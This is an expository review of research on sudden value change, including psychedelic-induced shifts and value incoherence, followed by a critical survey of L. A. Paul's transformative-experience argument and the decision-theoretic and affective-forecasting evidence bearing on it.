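In *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca suggest that some people change suddenly because they have reached a breaking point, and that the change resolves a discrepancy that has built up over years. William James similarly compared the mind to a weakened building that a shock brings down.

The best evidence that discrepancies among values come before value change is from *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024). It combined 13 longitudinal samples from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, in which 7,126 children and adolescents reported their values between two and six times. The researchers calculated how badly each participant's first answers fitted Schwartz's circle. A girl who cares a great deal about both thinking for herself and doing what others expect fits poorly, because those values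 conflict. So does a boy who cares a great deal about achievement but hardly at all about power, its neighbour on the circle.

Children whose values fitted together less well at the start changed their values more later. The average correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how Daniel and colleagues measured fit and change, so misfit accounted for about 2% to 16% of the variation in how much the children's values changed. Of 88 correlations, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The link was stronger when fit was measured against the typical pattern in the child's own sample than against Schwartz's theoretical circle. It differed little between age groups.

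This gives Miller and C'de Baca's idea some support, since conflicting values seem less stable. But the study measured change over months or years and does not show that any of it was sudden. Adults' values are also much more stable than children's, and nearly everyone in the research on quantum change was an adult. Daniel and colleagues did not establish a mechanism, but they suggest that children may dislike the inner tension, find it hard to act on conflicting goals, or gradually absorb a more coherent set of values from the people around them.

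Careless answering could also produce the same correlation. A child who picks answers almost at random will seem to have incoherent values, and will probably give different answers the next time even if their values haven't changed. Even if the changes were real, the main result is about how much the children changed, not whether the change resolved the conflict. Daniel and colleagues point out that a change in one value can create a conflict, which leads to further changes.

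The kind of discrepancy matters too. Newton's conflict was between a value and the way he earned his living, which a questionnaire about values alone would not have detected. He lived with it for years, until illness ended his career at sea. If conflicts like his are common, most of them presumably never end in a sudden change, and the theory would need to explain why some do.

### Suggestion and expectation

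The rival social account is simpler and holds that people change in the direction they expect or that others suggest. The review *Do psychedelics change beliefs?* argues that the drugs may alter how much a person's feelings and other people's suggestions influence what the person comes to believe, rather than create new beliefs. The beliefs someone brings to the session, including beliefs about what psychedelics do, could then shape both the experience and its long-term effects.

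Carhart-Harris and Friston describe people on psychedelics as hypersuggestible. They also repeat an old observation that in the psychedelic therapy of the 1950s and 1960s, Freudian therapists found Freudian material in their patients' experiences and Jungian therapists found Jungian material. They think this may be exaggerated, because two therapists could describe the same memory in different terms. But a patient who leaves with a Jungian interpretation may make different decisions from one who leaves with a Freudian one, even if both started from the same memory.

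Suggestion and loosened beliefs are compatible explanations. In the precision sum, the evidence at 1 could be a remark from a guide, a hymn or the mood of a group. This fits Timmermann and colleagues' finding that emotional synchrony predicted a later shift in belief. Worryingly, if suggestion supplies the direction of the change, that direction depends on who is doing the suggesting. Brouwer and Carhart-Harris note that interrogators have given people LSD alongside coercion and torture, and that researchers still debate whether such methods can implant beliefs.

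Some changes are hard to attribute to suggestion. Nobody prepared Cal, the would-be rabbi who became a Wiccan priestess, for the DMT in the cannabis at that party, and there is no sign that the other guests promoted Wicca. A defender of the social account could reply that Cal had come across Wicca elsewhere, but by that standard almost any outcome could be attributed to suggestion. The account is strongest where researchers can identify the suggestion beforehand, as they could in the trial that invited clergy to have a "sacred experience".

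### Blaise's argument about mood

Blaise (2026), in *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, argues that any theory of psychedelic therapy is incomplete if it leaves out affect, meaning how good or bad an experience feels. Blaise criticizes, among others, the philosopher Chris Letheby's theory that therapy works by letting people see their sense of self as a construct of the mind. Blaise imagines a smoker called Claire who comes to see herself this way. She might stop thinking of herself as a smoker, or she might decide that fighting an addiction is pointless if everything is a construct, and smoke more. Letheby's theory fits her recovery and her heavier smoking equally well.

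According to Blaise, positive affect determines whether a new belief changes a person. A good mood brings hopeful thoughts and memories to mind and makes them seem true. If the new belief is pleasant to hold, the person will return to it and act on it. Someone who concludes "I am capable" while feeling flat may accept the words without changing any further. Blaise cites research on depression in which reports of profound inner peace during the session were among the best predictors of recovery, while anxiety and confusion were associated with poorer results.

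Some people benefit from sessions they found very difficult. Blaise replies that these sessions help only if they end in relief, insight or hope. This may be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost anyone who has recovered can look back and find some relief. Blaise also assumes that outcomes are overwhelmingly positive. Results from controlled trials are more mixed, and EPISODE, for example, was inconclusive.

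The argument is also about therapy, which aims to make people feel better, but values can change without that. The woman in Miller and C'de Baca's study who came to sense evil as something real felt sad and guilty afterwards, but her standards had still changed. Positive affect could explain why people welcome a new priority and stick to it, but joy alone does not lead someone to value family over art. Blaise shows that loosened beliefs need something to give them a direction. Mood can supply part of that direction, and the rest has to come from what the person is paying attention to or what other people tell them.

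### Findings that would tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate suggestion from unselfing by giving people the same dose after different preparation. Half would spend the preparatory sessions on their ambitions and half on caring for others, and some people in each half would get a placebo instead of the drug. Suppose everyone starts at 0 on a scale from −1 (ambition) to +1 (care), and the preparation counts as evidence with a precision of 1. If suggestion provides the direction and the drug only loosens existing beliefs, the sum above puts the placebo groups at −0.2 and +0.2 and the drug groups at −0.5 and +0.5. The drug would widen the gap from 0.4 to 1.0 but leave the overall average at 0. If unselfing is right, the drug should also pull both groups towards care, so even the people who prepared by thinking about their ambitions would end up above −0.5.

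Testing whether mood explains the changes in values requires a different comparison, between experiences that feel equally good but differ in how much the sense of self fades. If both lead to the same changes in values, mood is probably the cause. In Calder and colleagues' survey, spirituality rose more after classic psychedelics than after MDMA, which also lifts mood. This is only weak evidence that feeling good is not enough, because the MDMA group was very small and the groups were not matched for mood.

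To test REBUS, researchers could ask people during the session how confident they are in particular beliefs and priorities, and check afterwards which of these have changed. If REBUS is right, the ones people lost the most confidence in should change the most. Someone who becomes surer of a new priority during the session without ever doubting the old one would fit SEBUS better.

Brouwer and Carhart-Harris propose testing their theory with inhaled carbon dioxide, which can cause panic or a pleasant experience resembling a psychedelic one. They predict that a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor would prevent the psychedelic-like effects. If it didn't, the proposed link between bodily stress and transformation would look doubtful. The theory also implies that people who have been under chronic stress should change more than others on the same dose of psilocybin.

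The built-up incoherence explanation is the easiest to test within an existing study, since it requires only a full values questionnaire at the start and again later. If it is right, adults whose values conflict most beforehand should be the most likely to change suddenly, and their values should conflict less afterwards. A placebo group would show how much of that drop in conflict comes from careless first answers, because people who answered at random the first time will tend to look more coherent the second time whether they took the drug or the placebo.

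## The argument that some choices cannot be evaluated in advance

Even with a correct theory of sudden value change, a person would not know what it will be like to live with their new values. Someone thinking of taking psilocybin, entering a monastery or having a child has to decide while they still hold their old values. Most people picture each future and pick the one they would rather live. L. A. Paul argues that when the experience is transformative, nobody can choose rationally in this way.

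### The vampire and the parent

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless and brings immortality, great strength and new senses. The reader's friends have all accepted. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, love their new lives, and say that no human can understand what being a vampire is like. A reader who wants to compare the two lives therefore knows what only one of them is like. Paul is also wary of the friends' advice, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

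Paul's main real-life case is a couple who are able to have a child and think hard about what it would be like. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) compares them to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Until then, she can't tell whether red will delight or terrify her. Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches them how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise a child of their own.

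The argument has five steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each possible outcome, as well as its probability.
2. In a personal choice like this one, part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, which comes from what it is like to live it.
3. A person can assess subjective value only by imagining the outcome from the inside.
4. Nobody can do this for an epistemically transformative outcome, because they have never experienced anything of that kind.
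5. The person therefore has no value to give that outcome, and cannot choose rationally by comparing what the options would be like.

The argument applies to refusing a transformative experience as much as to choosing one. A man who stays childless because he is sure he would hate being a father has no better grounds than a man who has a child because he is sure he would love it. Paul even accepts that it is not rational for people who cannot have children to grieve over the experiences they believe they are missing, though she adds that their grief is not wrong or blameworthy.

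Paul argues that decision theorists' rules for people who don't know the probabilities do not help, because these rules still need values for the outcomes. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the maximax rule picks the option whose best outcome is best. At an unfamiliar restaurant, a cautious diner could use maximin to choose a plain steak over an unusual seafood dish, because he knows what bad seafood is like. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite or anything similar doesn't have the values that either rule needs. Listing "it tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome isn't enough, because that leaves open how disgusting it would taste.

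### What the argument assumes

In the survey article *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) finds three assumptions underneath the argument:

- **Decision theory describes how people should deliberate.** Values and probabilities are real states of mind, and a rational person reaches a decision by weighing them.
- **Subjective value matters in these choices.** A person who ignores it has left out something they care about.
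- **People have to find subjective value by mental simulation.** Paul thinks a choice is authentic, or truly the person's own, only if they make it from their own point of view.

Many decision theorists reject the first assumption. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would. If rain is likely and he hates getting wet, he has picked the best option. He is rational under a theory that evaluates only the choice, but not under one that also evaluates his reasoning. Paul's argument is a problem mainly for the second kind of theory.

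Another tradition, common in economics, requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, should also prefer tea to water. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that Paul's argument does not undermine this requirement. A prospective parent can meet it without knowing what parenthood is like. But consistency does little to help someone who doesn't yet know whether she would prefer to have a child.

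### Ordinary uncertainty

People rarely know how their choices will turn out, and decision theory is designed for that situation. Villiger reports that Isaacs (2020) sees transformative choices as ordinary choices with a lot of uncertainty. On the standard theory, a person acts on their current preferences and does not first need to identify the values behind them.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that Paul's examples mix two kinds of ignorance. Mary doesn't know what red looks like, but she also doesn't know whether seeing it will be frightening, stressful or satisfying. Not knowing which of several outcomes will happen is the normal reason for using decision theory. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) makes a similar distinction for parents. Parents can't know in advance whether their baby will sleep well or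 whether they will have postpartum depression, but they can know a good deal about what each would be like.

Dougherty and colleagues also object that the argument proves too much. A first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood. If a person can't give parenthood a value, they can't work out the expected value of the date, or of almost anything else they do. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but the expected value of a low-stakes choice still can't be calculated if one of its possible outcomes can't be given a value.

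Paul answers the charge that this is ordinary uncertainty by arguing that probabilities are useless without values to multiply them by. She compares the person choosing to someone who has to decide what a lottery ticket is worth without knowing the prize. In a talk published by Edge, she goes further and suggests that, in a sense, such an outcome has no defined value for the person.

If that were right, it would be a problem for every version of decision theory. Pettigrew objects that her argument shows at most that people don't know how much they would value being a parent, and something can have a value that nobody knows yet. People can then treat the value of parenthood like any other uncertainty, such as the weather, and look for evidence about it.

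### Evidence from other people

The obvious evidence is what other people say. Suppose a woman rates a childless life at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She asks a large number of parents to rate their own lives on the same scale, and 70% say 80 while 30% say 10. She can use those figures without imagining anything:

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59

Since 59 is higher than 50, she should have the child if this is all she has to go on. Pettigrew uses the same method. He treats "I become a parent and value it at 80" and "I become a parent and value it at 10" as two ways the world might turn out, and gives each a probability. Every outcome then has a value, so step 5 of Paul's argument no longer follows.

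Dougherty and colleagues defend this use of testimony with an imaginary fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Thousands of people have gone in, had an experience unlike any other, and said that they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she would clearly be rational to go in. Dougherty and colleagues also point out that anyone can see a dog leaping around on a beach is enjoying itself, even though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Step 3 assumes that we can know how good an experience is only by knowing what it is like, but these are different kinds of knowledge.

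Paul has told Dougherty and colleagues that it can be rational to rely on testimony in a case like the Mystery Closet. But parents disagree with each other far more than the Closet's customers do, and the philosopher Sarah Moss has turned this into an argument on Paul's side. The woman in the example is not just any parent. She might belong to a group, such as people who never much wanted children, in which only 40% rate their lives at 80 and the rest rate them at 10. In that case the answer is different:

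0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38

This is lower than 50, so she should stay childless. Moss thinks that a probability can count as knowledge, but only for someone who can rule out belonging to a group with different odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call giving birth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't rule out being in the second group, so she doesn't know that her chance is 50%. Moss holds that in a high-stakes decision, a probability that falls short of knowledge cannot be a reason to act.

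The woman may know only that her chance of a good outcome is between 40% and 70%, which puts the expected value of having a child between 38 and 59. Pettigrew describes two rules she could follow. A liberal rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so she may choose either. A conservative rule permits only an option that is best for every probability in the range, so it permits neither.

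However, 59 can still be the right answer even if the woman does not know which group she belongs to. Suppose the less enthusiastic group makes up a quarter of all parents. The overall figure is 70% only if 80% of the other parents rate their lives at 80, which gives those other parents an average of 66. If she thinks she has a one in four chance of being in the less enthusiastic group, her expected value is 0.25 × 38 + 0.75 × 66, which is 59 again. Staying childless would be the better option only if she thought her chance of being in that group was above 57%. She might have good reason to think so, because many people who expected to dislike parenthood never became parents and so could not answer her question.

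Pettigrew objects that Moss's problem has nothing to do with transformation. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial and still be unable to rule out that her own patient belongs to a group with much worse odds. Dougherty and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty of decisions about parenthood to sparse and confusing evidence. They compare that evidence to a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, although everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

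Parents' ratings could also be misleading. Harman argues that parents who love their child can reasonably be glad that the child exists even if their own lives would have gone better without children. A parent who confuses being glad of the child with having a better life will give too high a rating. In the example, the case for having a child disappears if this confusion raises the average rating by nine points or more. Harman's remedy is to ask parents for their reasons. A father who lists what he gained and what he gave up is a better guide than one who says only that he can't imagine life without his daughter.

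### Whether a choice based on statistics is authentic

Even perfect statistics would not satisfy Paul. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because, according to the data, she will be better off without one. Paul finds this bizarre. In Paul's view, the choice is no longer authentic, because Sally has ignored her own feelings and based her decision on other people's experiences. Paul (2019) adds that a woman can learn from others that motherhood will make her happier without knowing what being a mother will be like.

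Bykvist (2015), in a review of Paul's book, sees nothing strange about Sally's decision. She wants a child because she expects to be happy, learns that she probably won't be, and changes her mind. She is still pursuing her own goal, now with better information about how to reach it. The choice would be inauthentic if Sally had no view of her own and stayed childless because a social scientist told her to. Dougherty and colleagues agree, and think Paul conflates two meanings of a first-person decision. A decision can aim at what the person herself wants without relying on what she can imagine.

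Paul allows an exception that weakens her position. According to Villiger, she accepts that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, because scientific evidence clearly shows how badly using it tends to turn out. If so, outside evidence is sometimes a good substitute for imagination. Heroin and parenthood then differ in the quality of the evidence, which is roughly what Dougherty and colleagues think.

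The same dispute affects psychedelic therapy. Informed consent normally requires patients to have relevant beliefs about what a treatment will do. Villiger reports that Jacobs (2023) doubts whether patients can give this kind of consent to a treatment that may shift their values in ways they can't foresee. Smith and Sisti (2021) think a more thorough consent process is enough, partly because psychotherapy can also change people deeply and nobody questions whether patients can consent to it. But psychotherapy works slowly, so a patient who dislikes where it is leading can stop, which isn't possible halfway through a psilocybin experience. Patients also have worse testimony to rely on than the woman in the example, because surveys that recruited people who felt transformed can't provide a figure comparable to her 70%.

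### Reasons that do not depend on experience

People often make big decisions for reasons that have little to do with how life will feel. Bykvist gives the examples of refusing to become a vampire because it would be immoral, and becoming a doctor to cure the illness that killed one's sister. He returns to Paul's argument with Stefánsson in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). According to Villiger, Bykvist, Stefánsson and Chang (2015) are among those who think such reasons often suffice for making a decision. The exception is what Bykvist and Stefánsson call a "texture fetishist", someone who judges an outcome largely by what it is like to experience. Kauppinen (2015) goes further, arguing that subjective value is generally irrelevant to life choices like these and that people should look for something objectively worthwhile that builds on what they have already done and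 fits their commitments.

Knowing how bad the alternative is can sometimes be enough to make a choice rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes McKinnon's (2015) example of a trans person who has severe depression and is at risk of suicide. They may not know exactly what transitioning will be like, but they know that carrying on as they are is terrible, so transitioning can be a rational choice.

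Paul has never denied that people can choose rationally on moral or other impersonal grounds. She replies that when someone also cares what their life will be like, the unknown value of the experience could outweigh everything else. Suppose the woman in the example has no testimony, but gives parenthood 15 points for continuing her family line, whatever the experience is like. Parenthood then beats a childless life, which she values at 50, only if the experience itself is worth more than 35, and Paul thinks she can't know whether it is. Villiger has defended this reply in earlier work. Paul admits that known values can outweigh the unknown one when the stakes are low. For example, a tourist with no idea what Vegemite tastes like could rationally try it for a large enough reward.

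The reply does not work against someone who thinks becoming a vampire is wrong however pleasant it is. For people who weigh the experience against their other reasons, it shows only that the experience might outweigh them. To judge whether it probably will, they would need to estimate how good or bad the experience is likely to be, which Paul says nobody can do. Their reasoning therefore has a gap, but that doesn't give them a reason to ignore what they do know.

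### How far imagination reaches

Other critics deny that parenthood is so hard to imagine. Harman had sometimes felt something like a parent's love for her sister, who is seven years younger, and had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had her own child, loving it felt much as she had expected. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his view, parents usually lose sleep and money, and many people already know what it is like to be short of both.

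Kind (2020) thinks imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting. Someone with a good imagination can start from babysitting and scale up step by step. Arpaly (2020) instead blames people's "crappy" imaginations. People overlook details that would have been obvious if they had thought of them, and trust their own picture so much that they disbelieve what others tell them. Both accounts imply that a person could in principle work out much of what a transformative experience is like, even if few manage it.

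Paul replies that Harman may already have had the important experience through her sister and her friend's baby, in which case having a child did not transform her epistemically. This reply preserves Paul's definition but weakens parenthood as an example, because parenthood is then transformative for some people and not for others, and nobody has shown how many prospective parents are like Harman. Still, a person who imagines parenthood vividly can't check how accurate the picture is until the child arrives. Studies that compare people's predictions with what happened can test how well people do in practice.

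Experience with something similar may not be enough either. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, suggests that some transformations happen because a person's outlook or social surroundings let them appreciate parts of an experience they had missed before. A man who has spent years around his friends' children might still be surprised by his own if he had never paid attention to what his friends enjoyed about theirs.

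According to Bykvist, Paul says in the afterword to her book that it is more plausible that only some features of an experience affect its subjective value. If so, people don't have to imagine the whole experience. Someone who has gone without sleep, loved another person and looked after someone vulnerable may know enough to give parenthood a rough value. Mary could likewise learn that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury. Dougherty and colleagues say that if she has hated every food like that, she can expect to hate Vegemite too.

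This makes step 4 much weaker for parenthood, but it remains strong for some other cases. Paul's example of a man deaf since birth who is considering a cochlear implant is one of the hardest for her critics, because he has no earlier experience of sound to help him imagine hearing. He may still be able to learn from people who have had the implant, but he would be relying on their testimony rather than his imagination.

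### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The objections so far assume that people can at least list what might happen. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue that Paul's problem is an example of the wider problem of how to act rationally under awareness growth, which Villiger defines as an expansion of the range of outcomes a person takes to be possible. Economists and decision theorists were discussing it decades before Paul's book.

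A transformative choice differs from a choice under ordinary uncertainty. A gambler doesn't know which number a die will show, but he can list all six. When he learns more, he shifts probability between outcomes already on his list. A human deciding whether to become a vampire may not be able to list every outcome. In a passage that Dougherty and colleagues quote, Paul suggests that a new vampire might find chicken blood revolting and crave human blood, and would then have to fight the urge to attack people for the foreseeable future. A reader weighing immortality against giving up sunlight may never have considered this possibility.

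The parent example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that, before asking anyone, the woman imagined only two kinds of parenthood, one worth 80 with a probability of 70% and one worth 10 with a probability of 30%. A friend then describes a third kind, in which a parent adores the child but is constantly afraid for it. The woman values that life at 30 and thinks it has a 20% chance of being hers. The 20% has to come from somewhere. If she takes it proportionally from the two outcomes she already had, they fall to 56% and 24%:

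0.56 × 80 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 53.2

If she thinks that some of the lives she had pictured as worth 80 would really be like this one, she takes it all from the first outcome:

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 49

She should have a child in the first case but not in the second. The usual rules for updating on evidence don't settle which is right, because they only shift probability among the possibilities already on her list. She could prepare by adding an entry for "something I haven't thought of", but she would have to give it a value, which brings back Paul's original difficulty.

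Pettigrew's method avoids part of this problem. If a person lists possible values instead of possible lives, the list includes every number from 0 to 100, and the entry for 30 covers the anxious parent's life. But it is still hard to decide how likely each number is. Without testimony, people usually do this by thinking about what might happen, so they leave out possibilities that have never occurred to them.

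If Steele and Stefánsson are right, Paul has found a real limit on planning, but it is not unique to new experiences. An investor in a new technology can also fail to foresee a whole type of outcome, even if the investment doesn't change what his life feels like. Paul thinks transformative choices raise a separate puzzle because people can't foresee part of who they will be. Awareness growth explains how someone's future could surprise them, but not why a surprise should matter more when it is about who they become.

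### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to find out what life as a parent or a vampire is like, rather than whether it will be better. She calls the value of finding out "revelatory value", and it does not depend on whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. A person can rationally choose the transformation because they want to make that discovery, or refuse it because they would rather keep the life they know.

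In Pettigrew's analysis, this changes the inputs to decision theory but not the theory itself. The person still lists outcomes and probabilities. But for becoming a parent, they enter the value to them of the revelation, which Paul thinks they can know, instead of the overall value of being a parent, which she thinks they can't.

The proposal has had little support, and Villiger describes three main objections to it. The first is that Paul's argument about swamping also applies to her own proposal. If the unknown quality of an experience could outweigh a person's moral reasons, it could also outweigh their curiosity. Someone might value the discovery at 20 points and then find their new life 60 points worse than the old one. Paul would have to explain why curiosity can decide the choice when a wish to continue the family line cannot, and Villiger writes that nobody has done so.

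Another objection concerns the kind of value revelation has. If its value lies in what the discovery feels like, it is subjective, and a person who has never made that discovery can't assess it in advance. If revelation is valuable because it is good to have a wide range of experiences, however they feel, then its value is non-subjective like any other, and by Paul's reasoning such values are not enough on their own. Bykvist adds that many people, including himself, don't care about what discoveries feel like, and he doubts that this makes them irrational. *Choosing to be changed* objects that people who chose for revelation alone would overlook their moral reasons and their practical identity.

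Finally, revelatory value is little help to someone choosing between two transformative options. A woman choosing between joining the army and having a child will learn something she could not otherwise have known, whichever she picks. If she is far more curious about one than the other, Paul could tell her to follow her curiosity. But it would be odd to become a soldier rather than a parent mainly because war seemed more interesting to find out about. Some people also come to wish they had not found out, like Elijah in the interviews about ontological shock.

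## Whether people can predict what a transformative experience will be like

Paul's argument depends partly on the psychological claim that people can't imagine a new kind of experience well enough to judge how good it would be. If so, they should be worse at predicting how they will feel after a transformative experience than after a familiar one. Decades of psychological research on such predictions, known as affective forecasting, can be used to test the claim.

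### Forecasts of happiness

In a typical forecasting study, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event, and another group reports how happy they are afterwards. On average, people overestimate how much events will affect them. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, asked whether this error is larger for transformative events.

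Mathony and Messerli started with 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and sorted them by the kind of event. An event counted as transformative if it was a new kind of experience for the participants and likely to change their preferences, as a serious illness might. It counted as familiar if neither was true, as with a football game. They left out studies that fit neither description, and the roughly 30% that were about particular emotions instead of general happiness. This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of familiar ones, with 4,104.

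The average gap between predicted and actual happiness was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for familiar ones. Mathony and Messerli conclude that being transformative does not make an experience harder to predict, and that Paul's main argument is mistaken if happiness is a fair measure of subjective value.

The two figures are almost identical, but the evidence that they are equal is weak. The statistical test treats all 5,030 participants as separate data points, although each study supplies only one estimate of the gap and only four studies cover transformative events. Repeating the comparison with studies as the data points, using the published figures, gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4. The true gap for transformative events could be from about 0.3 to 1.1, so people may be much better or much worse at predicting them.

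Comparing group averages can also hide large individual errors. Suppose half of the prospective parents in a study predict a happiness of 80 out of 100 and end up at 20, while the other half predict 20 and end up at 80. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 50, so the study would find no gap, even though everyone was wrong by 60 points. Paul asks how one person should choose, and that person needs to know which half they are in.

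Some of the error comes from the way researchers ask their questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, the source of the 84 studies, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that people who have just imagined an event take "How happy will you feel?" to mean how they will feel about that event. Later, researchers ask how happy they are in general, when the event may not be on their minds. In one experiment, 394 students predicted their reactions to the 2008 US presidential election. Their predictions were too extreme when compared with their later reports of happiness in general, but much more accurate when compared with their reported feelings about the result.

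The meta-analysis showed the same pattern. People overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers waited and then asked how they felt in general. The overestimate was 0.37 when researchers waited and then asked how they felt about the event, and close to zero when they asked this immediately. A prospective father might therefore correctly predict how he will feel when he thinks about his daughter but be wrong about how happy he will be on an ordinary day. Both predictions matter to his decision, but most forecasting studies test only the one about ordinary days.

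Mathony and Messerli reply that they are only comparing two kinds of event, so it does not matter how much of the error comes from the questions. This argument works if the two groups of studies used similar questions. With only four studies in one group, a difference in wording could easily hide a real difference in accuracy or create a false one.

On a poster about their study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that familiar events might be no easier to predict than transformative ones because the same biases may distort both kinds of prediction, and because people may misremember how the familiar experience felt. If so, Paul is wrong to think that transformative experiences are a special case, but only because people predict familiar ones badly too. That wouldn't make imagination a better guide to whether to have a child.

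People have other ways to estimate the value of something new. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) accept in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* that a diner can often guess how an unfamiliar dish will taste from its ingredients. Such guesses are better when the new thing closely resembles familiar ones. Someone who has rated four kinds of plum between 70 and 80 out of 100 can expect a fifth to score about the same. Someone who has never eaten a plum but has rated other fruits between 30 and 90 might guess 60, with much more room for error. The deaf man considering a cochlear implant has no similar experience to judge from, though he may know whether he generally enjoys new experiences.

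Chituc and colleagues think this method fails for transformative experiences, including parenthood. Harman and Kind would disagree about parenthood, and four forecasting studies cannot settle the question.

### Forecasts of changed values

Even perfect forecasts of happiness would not show that people can foresee changes in their values. Suppose a lawyer is thinking of becoming a nun. She expects to be about as happy in the convent as she is now, because she will miss her work but enjoy the quiet. Ten years later she is as happy as she predicted, but she no longer misses her work, because she has stopped caring about professional success. Researchers who compared only her predicted and actual happiness would count her forecast as accurate, even though she did not foresee this change in her values.

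In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked adults to rate how important a set of values was to them. Some also rated the values as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers then compared the change people predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered, for example 30-year-olds' predictions for their thirties with 40-year-olds' memories of theirs. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

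The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case the younger group's predictions could be correct. Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this objection for personality by using a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what their own participants remembered and larger than what other participants predicted. They had no such check for values. The objection is serious because people who attribute changed beliefs to a psychedelic do seem to remember their old beliefs as further from their present ones than they were.

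Asking people to fill in a questionnaire as their future selves can also miss changes they expect. A woman who rates ambition at 6 might be sure that her rating will change, but think it equally likely to fall to 3 or rise to 9. Her best single guess is still 6, the average of the two. The questionnaire would then record that she expects no change, when she expects a large one but doesn't know its direction.

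The study therefore gives some reason to think that people underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence is weaker for values than for personality. It also concerns predictions about ten years of ordinary life rather than the effects of a single event. Someone about to take psilocybin has at least been given a reason to think about whether they might change.

### How much the unknown value matters

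Bad predictions matter less if people have other good reasons for their choice. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, work out when an unknown subjective value can change a decision. In their example, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what being a parent will be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and money favours neither option. Leaving out the unknown part, the scores are:

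Having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

Staying childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

If parenthood would feel terrible, the whole remaining 0.25 goes to staying childless, which then scores 0.425, but having a child still scores higher. The unknown value can change the result only if its weight is larger than the gap between the known scores, here 0.4. If it has at least half of the total weight, it could overturn any combination of other reasons.

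Reuter and Messerli then asked 53 people without children to rate, from 0 to 10, how important six considerations would be in deciding whether to become a parent. Chituc and colleagues later asked 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 the same questions.

| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Costs and other external factors | 8.26 | 8.95 |
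| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| Imagining what it will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli converted each person's ratings into shares of the total. Imagining what parenthood will feel like received 17% on average, far below the 50% it would need to match all the other considerations combined. But six equally important considerations would each get 16.7%, so the figure mostly reflects the length of the list. Even someone who rated this item 10 would have to rate the other five 2 or less on average for it to reach 50%. If the researchers had split it into two items, such as the joys and the strains of parenthood, and people had rated each 7.68, the two together would have received about 30%.

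Only one participant rated imagining what the experience would feel like above everything else. This is better evidence because it does not depend on how the researchers calculated the shares, and it counts against Paul's claim that subjective value plays the central role in such decisions.

To estimate how often the unknown value would matter, Reuter and Messerli checked all 32 combinations in which each of the other five considerations counted fully for or fully against having a child. On average, the unknown value could change the result in 35% of them. They conclude that people have about a 65% chance of making a rational choice. However, the calculation treats all the combinations as equally likely. People whose partner, finances and goals all favour a child probably don't struggle with the decision, so the unknown value is likely to matter more often among people who do.

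Chituc and colleagues, including Paul, explain the ratings differently. People tend to give little weight to things they find hard to evaluate, even if they care about them. A shopper who can't judge a diamond's clarity will choose by size, though he would care about clarity if he learned to see it. In the same way, people may give more weight to costs than to what parenthood is like because costs are easier to work out.

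To test this, the researchers asked 100 participants to imagine that they could spend 24 hours in a possible future as a parent and return with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six said they would go, and 91% of those would pay for it. The median price was $150, but a few offers of up to $10 million raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who wanted children but were uncertain, 96% would go, compared with 47% of those who were certain they did not want any.

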